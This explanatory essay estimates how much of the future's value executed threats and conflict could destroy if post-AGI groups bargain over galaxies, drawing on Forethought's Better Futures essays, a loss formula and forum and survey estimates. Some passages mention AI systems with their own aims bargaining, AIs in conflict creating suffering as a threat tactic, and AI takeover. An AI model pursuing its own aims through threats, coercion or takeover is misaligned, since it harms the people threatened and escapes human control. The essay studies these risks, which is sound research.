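# How much long-run value would executed threats and conflict destroy?

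## Why threats matter for hopes of compromise

Advanced AI may speed up science and industry so much that a civilisation starting from Earth can settle other stars and, eventually, other galaxies. According to *How to make the future better*, nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 20 billion. States, companies, religious and political movements, and perhaps AI systems with aims of their own may have a say in what happens to those galaxies. These groups will want different things, and how good the future is for each group, judged by its own values, will depend a great deal on how they resolve their disagreements.

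Groups in power during a fast transition to advanced AI might fix terms for the long-term future well before anyone launches a space probe, and their successors might find those terms very hard to undo. The parties would be trading claims, options and contracts over places nobody has reached. *Carving up the future* compares this to Spain and Portugal drawing a line to divide the non-Christian world after a single voyage to the Caribbean and without maps. Waiting is also risky. In one scenario from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do), nobody makes early deals, one major power pulls ahead, and the losers find that it is too late to negotiate.

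### The case for compromise

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill made the case for optimism about such bargaining in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, August 2025). They start from the pessimistic premise that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the *achievable value*, meaning the value of the best future that anyone could reach. If that value is set at 1 and extinction at 0, a future worse than extinction has a negative value, and a mostly great future scores at least 0.5.

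One way to hit such a narrow target would be for nearly everyone with power to arrive at the right moral view and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. If there are moral truths, most people may find them alien and not be motivated by them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same view.

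Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement, where only a minority comes to hold the right view but can bargain with everybody else. This minority could be as small as a millionth of the population, weighted by power. They think this combination of partial moral agreement and trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. A *compromise*, or moral trade, is an agreement between groups with different values that each group prefers to no agreement.

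A small minority could get most of what it wants this way because people differ in how they value large amounts of resources. On a *linear view*, value keeps rising in proportion to the resources used, so a second galaxy put to the best use adds as much as the first. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, is the standard example. On a *bounded view*, value approaches a ceiling, and a small share of resources can achieve most of it. Someone whose ideal is a free, prosperous and varied human civilisation might think one solar system is enough for it.

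Suppose most of society holds a bounded view of that kind, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. The majority would get close to the most value its view allows, and the utilitarians would give up one galaxy in about 20 billion, a loss too small to matter even on a linear view. Each group would get very nearly the best future by its own values without having to persuade the other. If they instead split every galaxy evenly, the utilitarians would lose half of what they value and the majority would gain almost nothing.

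Groups can also differ in other ways that make compromise easier. Some may want resources soon, while others may be happy to wait. Some may want to avoid risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, while others will take the gamble on fair terms. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could found a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect very capable AI to remove some of today's obstacles to trade, since it could make unbreakable contracts and negotiate with almost no time or expense.

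The argument for compromise is weakest when both sides have linear views. Each side wants every galaxy for one very particular purpose, so neither has anything it can give up at little loss to itself. Superficial similarity can make this worse. For example, two groups devoted to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mostly about forests. Linear preferences may also become common, because very rich people will already have satisfied the wants that a modest amount of wealth can satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up only about one in a hundred of those whose preferences are roughly linear. The gain from compromise is therefore uncertain even without threats. Threats add a risk that bargaining leaves some groups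 worse off than if there had been nobody to bargain with.

### How a threat differs from a trade

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about whether animals suffer, and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he does not value at all. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that the world is no worse for the arrangement that made the trade possible. Here, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he hands over the resources or refuses.

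A *threat* is a commitment to do something because another party dislikes it, unless that party concedes something. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) gives lawyers a test that fits this definition well. It calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had it been impossible to make any threat. Alice's threat is contrived, since she would have no reason to go near the animals if she were not trying to influence Bob. Suppose instead that she farms them in bad conditions because that is the cheapest way to farm. If Bob pays her to stop, they are making a trade that leaves both better off than they would have been without the deal. The animals are equally at risk in the two cases, but only in the first is Bob's concern for them the reason for the risk.

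In practice the line is harder to draw, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* uses a default to distinguish blackmail from normal bargaining: a blackmailer leaves the target only with options worse than the default, while normal bargaining offers options better than it. But once two parties are bargaining, the default is no longer going to happen, and they can dispute what it was. In one case from *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. That looks like plain blackmail, but if the couple merely strayed into a shot of somebody else, he could say that he is charging for suppressing a picture he would otherwise have used. If he makes a habit of working in places where such couples meet, it is even less clear whether this is blackmail.

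This matters for any hope of outlawing threats. Most legal systems punish threats of violence and recognise that a person can sign a contract under duress, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that existing law does not prohibit every threat that could destroy value. They doubt that a system that reliably did so would be both stable and acceptable to all sides. Each group would presumably argue for a default that made its own demands look like offers.

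Instead of threatening cruelty, Alice could threaten to destroy something Bob treasures or to stop producing something he likes. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats because, with the same resources, she can usually get more leverage by threatening to create a specific harm than by threatening to remove a good.

Future bargainers may also find it easier to make threats that others believe. MacAskill's own summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, mentions groups that change their own motivations, or make binding commitments, so that they really will produce what others regard as bad unless they get more resources. Unbreakable contracts were one reason to expect trade to flourish, but it is hard to see how they could exist without making some of these threats possible. Targets might also use such commitments to bind themselves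 in advance never to give in.

### What the target loses

Alice may never make the threat, perhaps because she cannot make it believable, expects Bob to refuse, or has scruples. In that case, Bob keeps his resources, and they both keep their gains from trade.

If Alice makes the threat and Bob gives in, no animal suffers, but resources that would have gone to purposes he values now go to purposes he does not. This is *extortion*, which means gaining resources by threats, whether or not anyone carries them out. How much Bob loses depends on his view of value. On a linear view, handing over half his galaxies loses him half of what he could have achieved with them. On a bounded view, he might give up most of his galaxies and still achieve close to the maximum possible value. In either case, a galaxy he surrenders has zero value to him, not negative value, as long as Alice uses it for things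 he is indifferent to.

Threats can cause great losses even if none are carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. If so, they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer qualms about making threats.

If Bob refuses and Alice does what she said she would, the result is an *executed threat*, which can push value below zero. Alice is now spending resources on producing something she chose because Bob considers it bad. For Bob, a galaxy used this way is worse than an empty one. How much worse depends on how much harm a unit of resources can do compared with the good it could have done. If the ratio were a hundred to one, executed threats that used one per cent of all resources would be enough to make the whole future negative.

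The ratio might be high for several reasons. Some moral views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Others limit how good the future can be but not how bad. It could also be an empirical fact that certain harms take fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

People with bounded views looked easy to satisfy through compromise, but they may also be the easiest to hurt through threats, depending on how their view combines goods and bads. If it subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, a small quantity of executed threats does little damage to a very large and good civilisation. If it adds up the goods and the bads separately, each with its own limit, a small quantity can do great damage. Forethought's illustration of the separate method supposes that goods and bads count equally and that a fine civilisation around one star gets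 at least half way to the ceiling. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bads gets at least half way to the floor. A civilisation spread over all 10²² stars within reach would then fall short of a mostly great future if a single star's worth of its resources went to bad ends.

### Threats as a kind of conflict

Threats are one of several ways bargaining can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the parties' aims partly agree and partly clash. In such an outcome, at least one party could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. This deliberately broad definition covers wars and lawsuits, and also the slow exhaustion of a shared fishery, where nobody attacks anybody. For estimating losses, it is enough to count as *conflict* any outcome that is worse for all parties than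 some agreement open to them. The main cases are war and executed threats.

An executed threat meets this description almost by definition. Alice has used resources on something she never wanted for its own sake, Bob has got something he hates, and both would have preferred her to leave the animals alone and use the resources for herself. War is similar, since both sides would usually have done better to agree on the final division of territory without fighting. Successful extortion is different because once Bob has given Alice what she demanded, there may be no way to help him without hurting her. The outcome can therefore be on the Pareto frontier, however unjust it is. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among their instances of conflict, but when estimating losses it is safer to treat successful extortion separately, because a transfer from Bob to Alice has to be counted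 differently from a harm that neither of them wanted.

Some people conclude that rivals should not expand into space separately. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worries that two competing systems would bring war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. The commenter would prefer a single AI system in which the United States and China each had some influence, because they think moral trades are easier to make inside one agent than between two.

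MacAskill is optimistic about trade, but with what he calls a big caveat, that this leaves aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that they left negative futures out of the series to keep its argument focused, and that neither of them considers such futures very unlikely in absolute terms. The two say they have not looked far into threats in particular, and public estimates are scarce. They think that if value-destroying threats can be prevented, compromise would fail to deliver a mostly great future only on linear views. If such threats can't be prevented, they think the threats might take away most of the value of these futures or leave them worse than extinction. These two prospects are so far apart that we have to estimate the sizes involved to tell whether the expected loss from executed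 threats and conflict would cancel the expected gain from compromise.

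## How to write the loss as a sum

The earlier example, in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources and bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, comes from a footnote by Moorhouse and MacAskill. They say the future would then certainly be negative. In the same footnote, they say that if goods and bads weigh equally, as they do for classical utilitarians, even the worst possible threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points.

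A short formula reproduces both results and lets a reader try other numbers:

V = g(1 − e) − ke

Here V is the value of the future as a fraction of achievable value. The *executed-threat share*, e, is the expected fraction of all resources spent carrying out threats. The *weight of bads*, k, is the disvalue one unit of resources can create, relative to the value of that unit's best use. The *value from compromise*, g, is the fraction of achievable value that compromise would secure if nobody carried out a threat. The first term is the value from the remaining resources, and the second subtracts the harm from executed threats. The formula is original to this reference, as is all the arithmetic below beyond the two results in the footnote.

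With g = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 1, V is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Half of the 0.02 loss is the good that 1% of resources would otherwise have done, and half is the harm they do instead. With k = 100, V is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. This result is certain, as stated in the footnote, because g is never more than 1, so the other 99% of resources can't contribute more than 0.99.

Subtracting V from g gives a loss of (g + k)e. Each percentage point of resources that goes to executed threats therefore reduces value by g + k percentage points.

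### What the numbers on the scale mean

The scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1 comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*. The essay defines the best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things might go. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This requires a moral view that can consistently rank any two prospects, and not all moral views can do that.

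The same method gives a meaning to k. On a linear view, a future in which all resources went to the worst harms would be worth −k. Someone who thinks k is 1 would gamble between that future and the best one, rather than accept certain extinction, if the chance of the best future were above 50%. Someone who thinks k is 100 would need that chance to be above 100/101, or about 99%. Anyone who finds a proposed k hard to judge can ask which odds they would accept.

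A small V can also mislead. In the *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse warned that stating value as a fraction of the best feasible future makes a future worth 0.00001 sound barren, when it could be far better than the present world. On a linear view, a flourishing civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth. Likewise, if k is 1, a threat carried out with one galaxy's resources would barely change V, even though it would be a horror of unprecedented scale.

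V is also conditional on survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. V stands in for the second factor, so an estimate of the future's overall expected value would multiply V by the chance of survival.

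### The weight that cancels everything

Setting V to zero and solving for k gives the weight at which executed threats cancel all the value that compromise secures:

k = g(1 − e)/e

If e is 1%, this cancelling weight is 99 when g is 1 and 9.9 when g is 0.1. The lower g is worth trying because MacAskill's best guess for the value of the future, given survival and setting s-risks aside, is something like 5–10%. His guess covers every route to a good future, so it is only a loose stand-in for g.

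A less successful compromise leaves less value for threats to destroy, but makes it easier for them to destroy all of it. With equal weights and e at 1%, threats destroy 2% of the value if g is 1 and 11% if g is 0.1. The table gives V for a range of weights, again with e at 1%.

| Weight of bads (k) | V if g = 1 | V if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.001 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.901 |
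| 10,000 | −99.01 | −99.901 |

The ends of this range have some basis in the literature. In a reply to Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Simon Knutsson (2017) reads Shulman as arguing that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. For a classical utilitarian, that would put k at 1. At the other end, Forethought uses −10,000 as an illustrative value for the worst feasible future on a view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad. Some views may imply an even higher k, and bads could also take fewer resources to create than goods.

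For a given e, whether V is positive depends only on the ratio of k to g. With e at 1%, V is negative whenever k is more than 99 times g. This helps because both k and g depend on how good the best possible use of resources would be, which nobody knows. If the best use turned out to be ten times as good as previously thought, and everything else stayed the same, g and k would both fall to a tenth of their previous values and V would keep its sign.

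If we average over moral views to get a single value of k, the result depends on how we put the views on a common scale. Forethought gives the example of someone who divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views, on which the worst feasible future is worth −1, −1 and −10,000. The plain average is about −3,334, and nearly all of it comes from the third view. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, and Forethought says this assumption is arbitrary.

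Forethought then used several scales to compare two options. The cautious option offered a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offered a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If every view is scaled to have the same gap in value between extinction and the best future, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction. If each view's values are scaled to have the same statistical spread, the cautious option is slightly better than the ambitious one. If the scale is set by comparing the views in pairs, the ambitious option is much better. Because the ranking depends on the scale, it is safer to calculate V separately for several values of k than to average them.

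### Why only the expected share matters

V falls linearly as e rises, so a 10% chance that threats take up 10% of resources has the same expected value as a certainty that they take up 1%. With g = 1 and k = 100, the certain 1% gives V = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The gamble gives a 90% chance of V = 1 and a 10% chance of V = 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, which average to 0.9 − 0.91 = −0.01.

This makes estimation much easier, because it requires only the average share of resources that threats take up, not how threats would be distributed across possible futures. It also means that a remote possibility can dominate the estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance that half of all resources go to executed threats adds 0.05 percentage points to e, which at k = 100 reduces value by about 5 percentage points.

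The shortcut also assumes that k and g don't vary with e, but they may well vary with it. If harm takes few resources to produce, threats will be more tempting, so the futures with the most executed threats will also be the ones where each does most damage. For example, suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 199, and executed threats take up 2% of resources in the second case and none in the first. The averages are 100 and 1%, and multiplying them gives an expected harm of 1. The true figure is half of 199 × 0.02, or 1.99, so multiplying the averages misses almost half the expected harm.

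### Views that the formula does not fit

The formula also works for two kinds of view that put a ceiling on value. The first kind applies the ceiling to the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Anything that people from Earth do would then be a tiny change to a huge total, and value is nearly linear over so small a change. Forethought therefore treats these views as linear in practice, along with the second kind, whose ceiling is extremely high.

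It fails when the ceiling applies only to the difference our civilisation makes and is low enough for us to approach. How it fails depends on whether the view totals goods and bads jointly or separately. If G is the quantity of goods, B the quantity of bads and v the curve that bends towards the ceiling, the joint total is v(G − B) and the separate total is v(G) + v(−B).

Forethought's example compares a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. We can illustrate this with the curve v(x) = x/(1 + x), mirrored below zero for bads, which equals 0.5 at one unit and approaches 1 without reaching it. On joint totalling, the mixed future is worth v(10 − 1) = 0.90 and the pure one is worth v(5) = 0.83, so the mixed future is better. On separate totalling, the mixed future is worth v(10) − v(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, less than half as much as the pure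 one.

The gap grows with scale. Let one unit be a star system's worth of goods or bads, and suppose civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses 1% of them for executed threats. If goods and bads are totalled separately, the goods come to almost exactly 1 and the bads to almost exactly −1, so V is about zero. Cutting the share to a millionth of 1% would still leave 10¹⁴ star systems of bads, and V would still be about zero.

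On this view, the quantity to estimate is the chance that anyone carries out threats on more than a handful of star systems, not the expected share. If the share is certain to be 1%, V is about 0. If there is a 10% chance that the share is 10%, and it is otherwise zero, the expected share is still 1%, but V is about 1 nine times out of ten and about 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9.

Under joint totalling, V instead changes abruptly at the cancelling weight, which still marks the point where the future turns bad. If e is 1% and the rest of civilisation produces goods, V stays close to 1 while k is below 99 and drops to nearly −1 once k is above it. A gamble can also be worse than a certainty. If k is 20 and e is certain to be 1%, V is about 1. If e instead has a 10% chance of being 10%, the average V falls to 0.8, because in the bad case the harms outweigh the goods by more than two to one.

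Forethought counts this cliff as an objection to joint totalling. Under joint totalling, a universe with millions of galaxies of bads, and just enough goods to balance them, would become nearly ideal if one good civilisation were added around one star. Forethought also doubts that there is a floor on how bad things can get. A view that totals goods and bads separately and has such a floor could, near the floor, recommend adding any amount of further suffering to gain a few more goods.

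The last case is separate totalling with a ceiling and no meaningful floor. Forethought considers this perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, and it is also the one on which threats do the most damage. If each star system of bads subtracts 0.5, two star systems out of 10²² cancel a future that has reached the ceiling. V is again close to linear in e, so the expected share is the right quantity to estimate, but k is about 5 × 10²¹.

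### The verdict for each type of view

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what each type of view implies if executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Type of view | Is a mostly great future likely? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, joint totalling, bads do not weigh very heavily | Likely | Plenty of goods remain after subtracting the bads |
| Ceiling, joint totalling, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Executed threats eat into the value of the goods |
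| Ceiling, separate totalling, floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely; net value is zero at most | Society probably reaches both the ceiling and the floor |
| Ceiling, separate totalling, no floor or a much deeper one | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | The bads outweigh the goods |
| No ceiling, bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain | It depends on whether the same resources can also serve other groups' values, which is unlikely between linear views |
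| No ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Executed threats eat into the value of the goods |

In the fifth row, with equal weights and e at 1%, threats subtract at most 2 points, and the main doubt is whether g is high. In every other row except the first, threats alone could rule out a mostly great future.

The verdict in the first row is less secure than it looks. People with a low ceiling might keep only the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians, and one galaxy produces a small quantity of goods. If executed threats took up 1% of 20 billion galaxies, there would be 200 million galaxies of bads and one galaxy of goods, so joint totalling would put the result far below zero even at equal weights. The verdict holds only if these people also see a good deal of value in what happens in the other galaxies, which they might if the utilitarians fill them with happy lives.

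### Losses that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only executed threats. Bargaining can go wrong in other ways, and most of them waste resources without creating anything bad.

- Extortion moves resources to people who will use them for other ends.
- Arming uses up resources on weapons and defences. The cost of making threats believable, or of resisting them, belongs here too.
- Fighting can destroy resources outright, so that nobody gets to use them.
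- Trades can fail because the parties don't trust each other, or because a group stays away from bargaining for fear of threats.

On a linear view, a resource lost in any of the first three ways is worth zero to the group that loses it, and one used for an executed threat is worth −k. Which kind of loss is larger depends on the share of resources each takes up and on how large k is relative to g. Suppose that g is 1, that extortion, arming and destruction take up 10% of resources, and that executed threats take up 1%. The first three then reduce value by 10 points, whatever k is. Executed threats reduce it by 2 points if k is 1 and by 101 points if k is 100.

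The term g(1 − e) already removes the good that the threatened resources would have done, so k should measure only the harm. Setting k to the whole distance between a galaxy of suffering and a galaxy of happiness counts the missing happiness twice. If suffering and happiness are weighted equally, that would turn a loss of 2 points into a loss of 3.

Failed trades raise a similar problem. An estimate of g already accounts for them if it reflects how often real bargaining breaks down, but not if it assumes perfect bargaining. Similarly, the estimate already accounts for extortion if it starts from the shares of resources that groups hold after threats have changed those shares.

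An event can also be both an executed threat and a destroyed resource, as when Alice threatens to wreck one of Bob's galaxies and then does so. Bob loses the good he would have done there, but nobody has filled the galaxy with suffering, so applying k to it would overstate the loss whenever k is above zero. The galaxy should be counted as a destroyed resource, and e should include only what Alice spent on producing things that Bob considers bad.

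## What has been estimated so far

The 1% share of resources in the examples above is an assumption, and public writing offers little to replace it with. The *Better Futures* essays, the forum debates about them and the main surveys of AI risk give no probability that anyone will carry out threats, and no estimate of the resources those threats would use. Some of the numbers they do contain are still useful for gauging roughly how much value there is to lose and how small e would have to be for threats not to matter.

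### Why so little is public

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who have not studied threats closely themselves, call public writing on them "very limited". Forethought points readers to only two works on the subject, both from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks: the preface to Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, and Tobias Baumann's proposal for deflecting threats.

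Part of the reason is caution. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, just learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so people are reluctant to share their research widely. They don't explain how, but publishing estimates is one plausible way. A threatener has to know what the target dreads and roughly how much the target would give up to avoid it, and a group that published a careful estimate of how bad certain harms would be by its own values would reveal both.

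This makes the lack of estimates hard to interpret. Normally, if nobody has measured a risk, that is weak evidence that informed people think it is small. With threats, the people who think the risk is large have the most reason to keep quiet about it. But the silence doesn't show that someone has a large unpublished estimate, since the difficulty of the question could also explain it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online debates about AI safety, said he was about as pessimistic as MacAskill about the value of the future given survival, but was reluctant to give a number because he was very unsure how to quantify it. The share of resources that threats will take up is, if anything, harder to quantify.

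### MacAskill's estimate of the future's value

The published figure closest to V is MacAskill's. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Better Futures* then moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis of them brought him down slightly, to 5–10%. In the passage, which Dai quotes in the forum discussion, MacAskill attributes the change to arguments and mentions no new data. Because arguments raised the estimate at least fivefold, it is probably less certain than the 5–10% range suggests.

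It is also an average, and very different sets of futures can have the same average. The forum post *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* uses a toy model in which survival brings a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other future is worth 1% as much. The average is about 11% of the value of a near-best future, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the near-best futures. If the real distribution looks like this, threats could destroy most of the expected value by spoiling only those futures, whereas if every future is worth about 11%, threats would have to be common to do the same damage.

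Subtracting a loss due to threats from MacAskill's 5–10% could count at least part of that loss twice. His estimate sets s-risks aside, which suggests that it leaves out the harm done by executed threats. But *Convergence and Compromise* considers threats before it reaches its overall conclusion, so anyone who arrived at 5–10% through that argument may already have lowered the chances of a successful compromise to account for them.

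If e is 1% and k is 10, the formula's result depends on what MacAskill's estimate already includes. If 7.5%, the middle of his range, is the value before any allowance for threats, V is 0.075 × 0.99 − 0.1, or about −0.026, and the future is worse than extinction. If he has already subtracted the good that the threatened resources would have done, but not the harm, V is −0.025. If he has subtracted both, V is 0.075, and compromise without threats would have been worth about 18%. Whether his estimate already excludes the forgone good therefore makes almost no difference, but subtracting the harm twice can make a positive future appear negative.

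With equal weights (k = 1), there is much less to worry about. V is 0.064 if the 7.5% excludes the effect of threats and 0.075 if it fully includes it, and both values are within MacAskill's range.

*Convergence and Compromise* uses another 10% figure in an argument against seeking personal power. It supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and the value given survival is 10%, in a scenario where humans, aliens and AIs broadly come to agree about morality. Both numbers are assumptions made only for the comparison, not forecasts.

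### Numbers from the forum debates

A much lower figure appears in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures where we survive. Tyler John, a philosopher who advises philanthropists, expected a spacefaring civilisation from Earth to attain around 0.0001% of all possible value. He thinks our descendants will use most of the energy in the universe, but mainly to make copies of themselves or digital slaves, which he considers very inefficient ways of creating value.

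MacAskill objected that such a low number is hard to maintain under moral uncertainty, and asked John how likely he thought it was that he could get most of what he wanted through trade. John replied that there was maybe a 1 in 20 chance of a "suitably ideal kind of trade". Even then he did not expect to get much of what he wants, because he and other people both want stars. He saw some hope in paying the owners of digital slaves to make the slaves extremely happy, which would not require anyone to give up a star. He added that he had no clear view and that further reflection could change his mind a lot.

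John also came closest in the symposium to forecasting e. He tends to give s-risks low priority because he expects accidental and intentional suffering to be "a very small portion" of what our descendants choose to do with energy. Suffering created by threats is one kind of intentional suffering, so it could make up only part of that portion.

Executed threats cancel out everything else when V is zero, which happens when their share of resources is e = g/(g + k). With equal weights and MacAskill's 5–10% for g, that share is between 4.8% and 9.1%. With John's one in a million, it is about one in a million. That would still be 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, but most people would round such a small share to zero. John's optimism about the bad uses of energy is therefore much less reassuring, given how pessimistic he is about the good uses.

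One reason to think threats could do that much damage on a view like his is that people living ordinary lives produce value inefficiently, as a by-product of doing other things, while someone carrying out a threat is trying to make something as bad as possible. John also worried that the worst extremes might matter more than the best, since maximising pleasure feels "meh" to him and maximising suffering sounds awful. But he thinks at most a handful of people share his exact values. Threateners would have little reason to target so few people, and what they created to frighten someone else might be far from the worst thing according to John's values.

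Some writers are more pessimistic about the value of the future but don't give a figure. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* questions the assumption that human survival and interstellar colonisation have a highly positive expected value. In the discussion thread with Moorhouse, a reader argued that the future should be neutral in expectation, which amounts to a V of about zero, because people will modify themselves and their descendants until they are very different from us. But this argument is about drifting values and would apply even if nobody ever made a threat.

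### Writing on risks of astronomical suffering

A published probability for executed threats would most likely appear in the literature on s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses how likely these risks are without giving numbers. Its clearest comparison is that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than risks such as human extinction.

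Even an estimate for s-risks would need a lot of adjustment before it could serve as e, because s-risks include much more than executed threats. DiGiovanni follows Baumann in dividing them by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilisation runs vast computations that contain suffering minds. DiGiovanni cites Brian Tomasik, among others, on this danger. Natural s-risks occur without anyone's intervention, such as the suffering of animals on other planets. Agential s-risks are deliberate, and their causes include sadistic rulers, a desire for retribution, AI systems that try to cause suffering because their training went wrong, and conflict between AI systems with different goals. Executed threats belong mainly under conflict between AI systems, although these causes overlap. For example, a dictator who punishes rule-breakers savagely to display his power is both taking revenge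 and carrying out a threat.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an s-risk is 1%, that a quarter of this comes from executed threats, and that in those cases the threats take up 10% of all resources. Multiplying the three gives an e of 0.025%. With k at 100, that would reduce the value of the future by 2.5 percentage points, a third of the middle of MacAskill's range. Using the 1% chance of an s-risk as e would make the loss forty times as large.

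DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than increasing suffering. He credits the point about incentives to Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz's 2018 work on the expected value of reducing extinction risk. It is a good argument against expecting cruelty for its own sake, since few people want suffering and the rest will spend their resources on other things.

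The incentive argument is weaker when applied to threats. Alice had no wish to mistreat animals, and would commit to doing so only because Bob cared. DiGiovanni makes the same point about AI systems in conflict, which might create disvalue as a tactic even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. He also cites Baumann's broader worry that technological progress could give powerful agents the means and the incentive to increase suffering even if they don't want more of it. The incentive argument still has some force, because all parties to a conflict would prefer to avoid an outcome that is worse for each of them. Whether they would manage to avoid it depends on why bargaining fails.

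### Why surveys of catastrophe don't answer the question

Surveys of experts and forecasters have produced many more estimates, nearly all about extinction or loss of control. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a forum post from August 2025, MacAskill cites a 4% risk of extinction from the forecasting website Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century, a broader category than extinction.

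These questions concern whether a future of any value happens, while e describes what people do with resources if it does. Two forecasters might both put the risk of extinction at 4%, but if one expects a single peaceful government to settle space and the other expects ten rival blocs to threaten each other for millions of years, their estimates of e will be very different. The risk of extinction is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk from threats, because nearly all executed threats in space would happen in futures where someone survived, and a pandemic that killed everyone would involve no threats.

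Whether humans lose control doesn't determine whether threats occur either. A single AI system that took over would have no rivals left on Earth to threaten, but several AI systems with different aims could threaten each other. Humans who kept control could also threaten each other.

The answers also depend heavily on what counts as extinction. In the symposium, MacAskill distinguished the extinction of humans and their descendants from the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. He gave a probability of 1–5% to a catastrophe this century after which technologically capable intelligence never evolved on Earth again. Moorhouse put the probability of the literal extinction of intelligent life this century at much less than 1%, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development,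 thought a misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere this century unless the world enforced a moratorium. He doubted that the AI left behind would count as life or matter morally.

DiGiovanni's comparison and MacAskill's estimate can't be combined to show that the probability of the worst s-risks is well below 5%. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but MacAskill's 1–5% is for the extinction of all intelligent life. Human extinction could be far more likely than 5% if AI systems replaced us, and the upper limit on the probability of the worst s-risks would then be higher too.

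More recent answers don't help much. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential-risk work gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad, so a high answer doesn't necessarily mean a low V, let alone a high e. All 59 had also already chosen to work on these risks.

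An older survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021), now mainly of historical interest, came a little closer to conflict because war was one of its scenarios. The researchers surveyed assumed that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. Their answers give war's share of AI catastrophes. Multiplying that share by the probability of an AI catastrophe would give a probability of war, but it would still leave out every war that civilisation survived and every threat carried out without a war.

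The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger included a question about the next thousand years. Serious bargaining over space could begin in that time. But the question was about AI causing very bad outcomes for humanity, which can happen without anyone carrying out a threat. Measuring e by survey would require asking what fraction of all the resources our civilisation ever uses will go into carrying out threats.

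### The figures side by side

The table contains no direct estimate of the probability of executed threats or of the expected share of value lost to them. The only entry that gives such a share is the 1% in Moorhouse and MacAskill's footnote, which they chose as an example.

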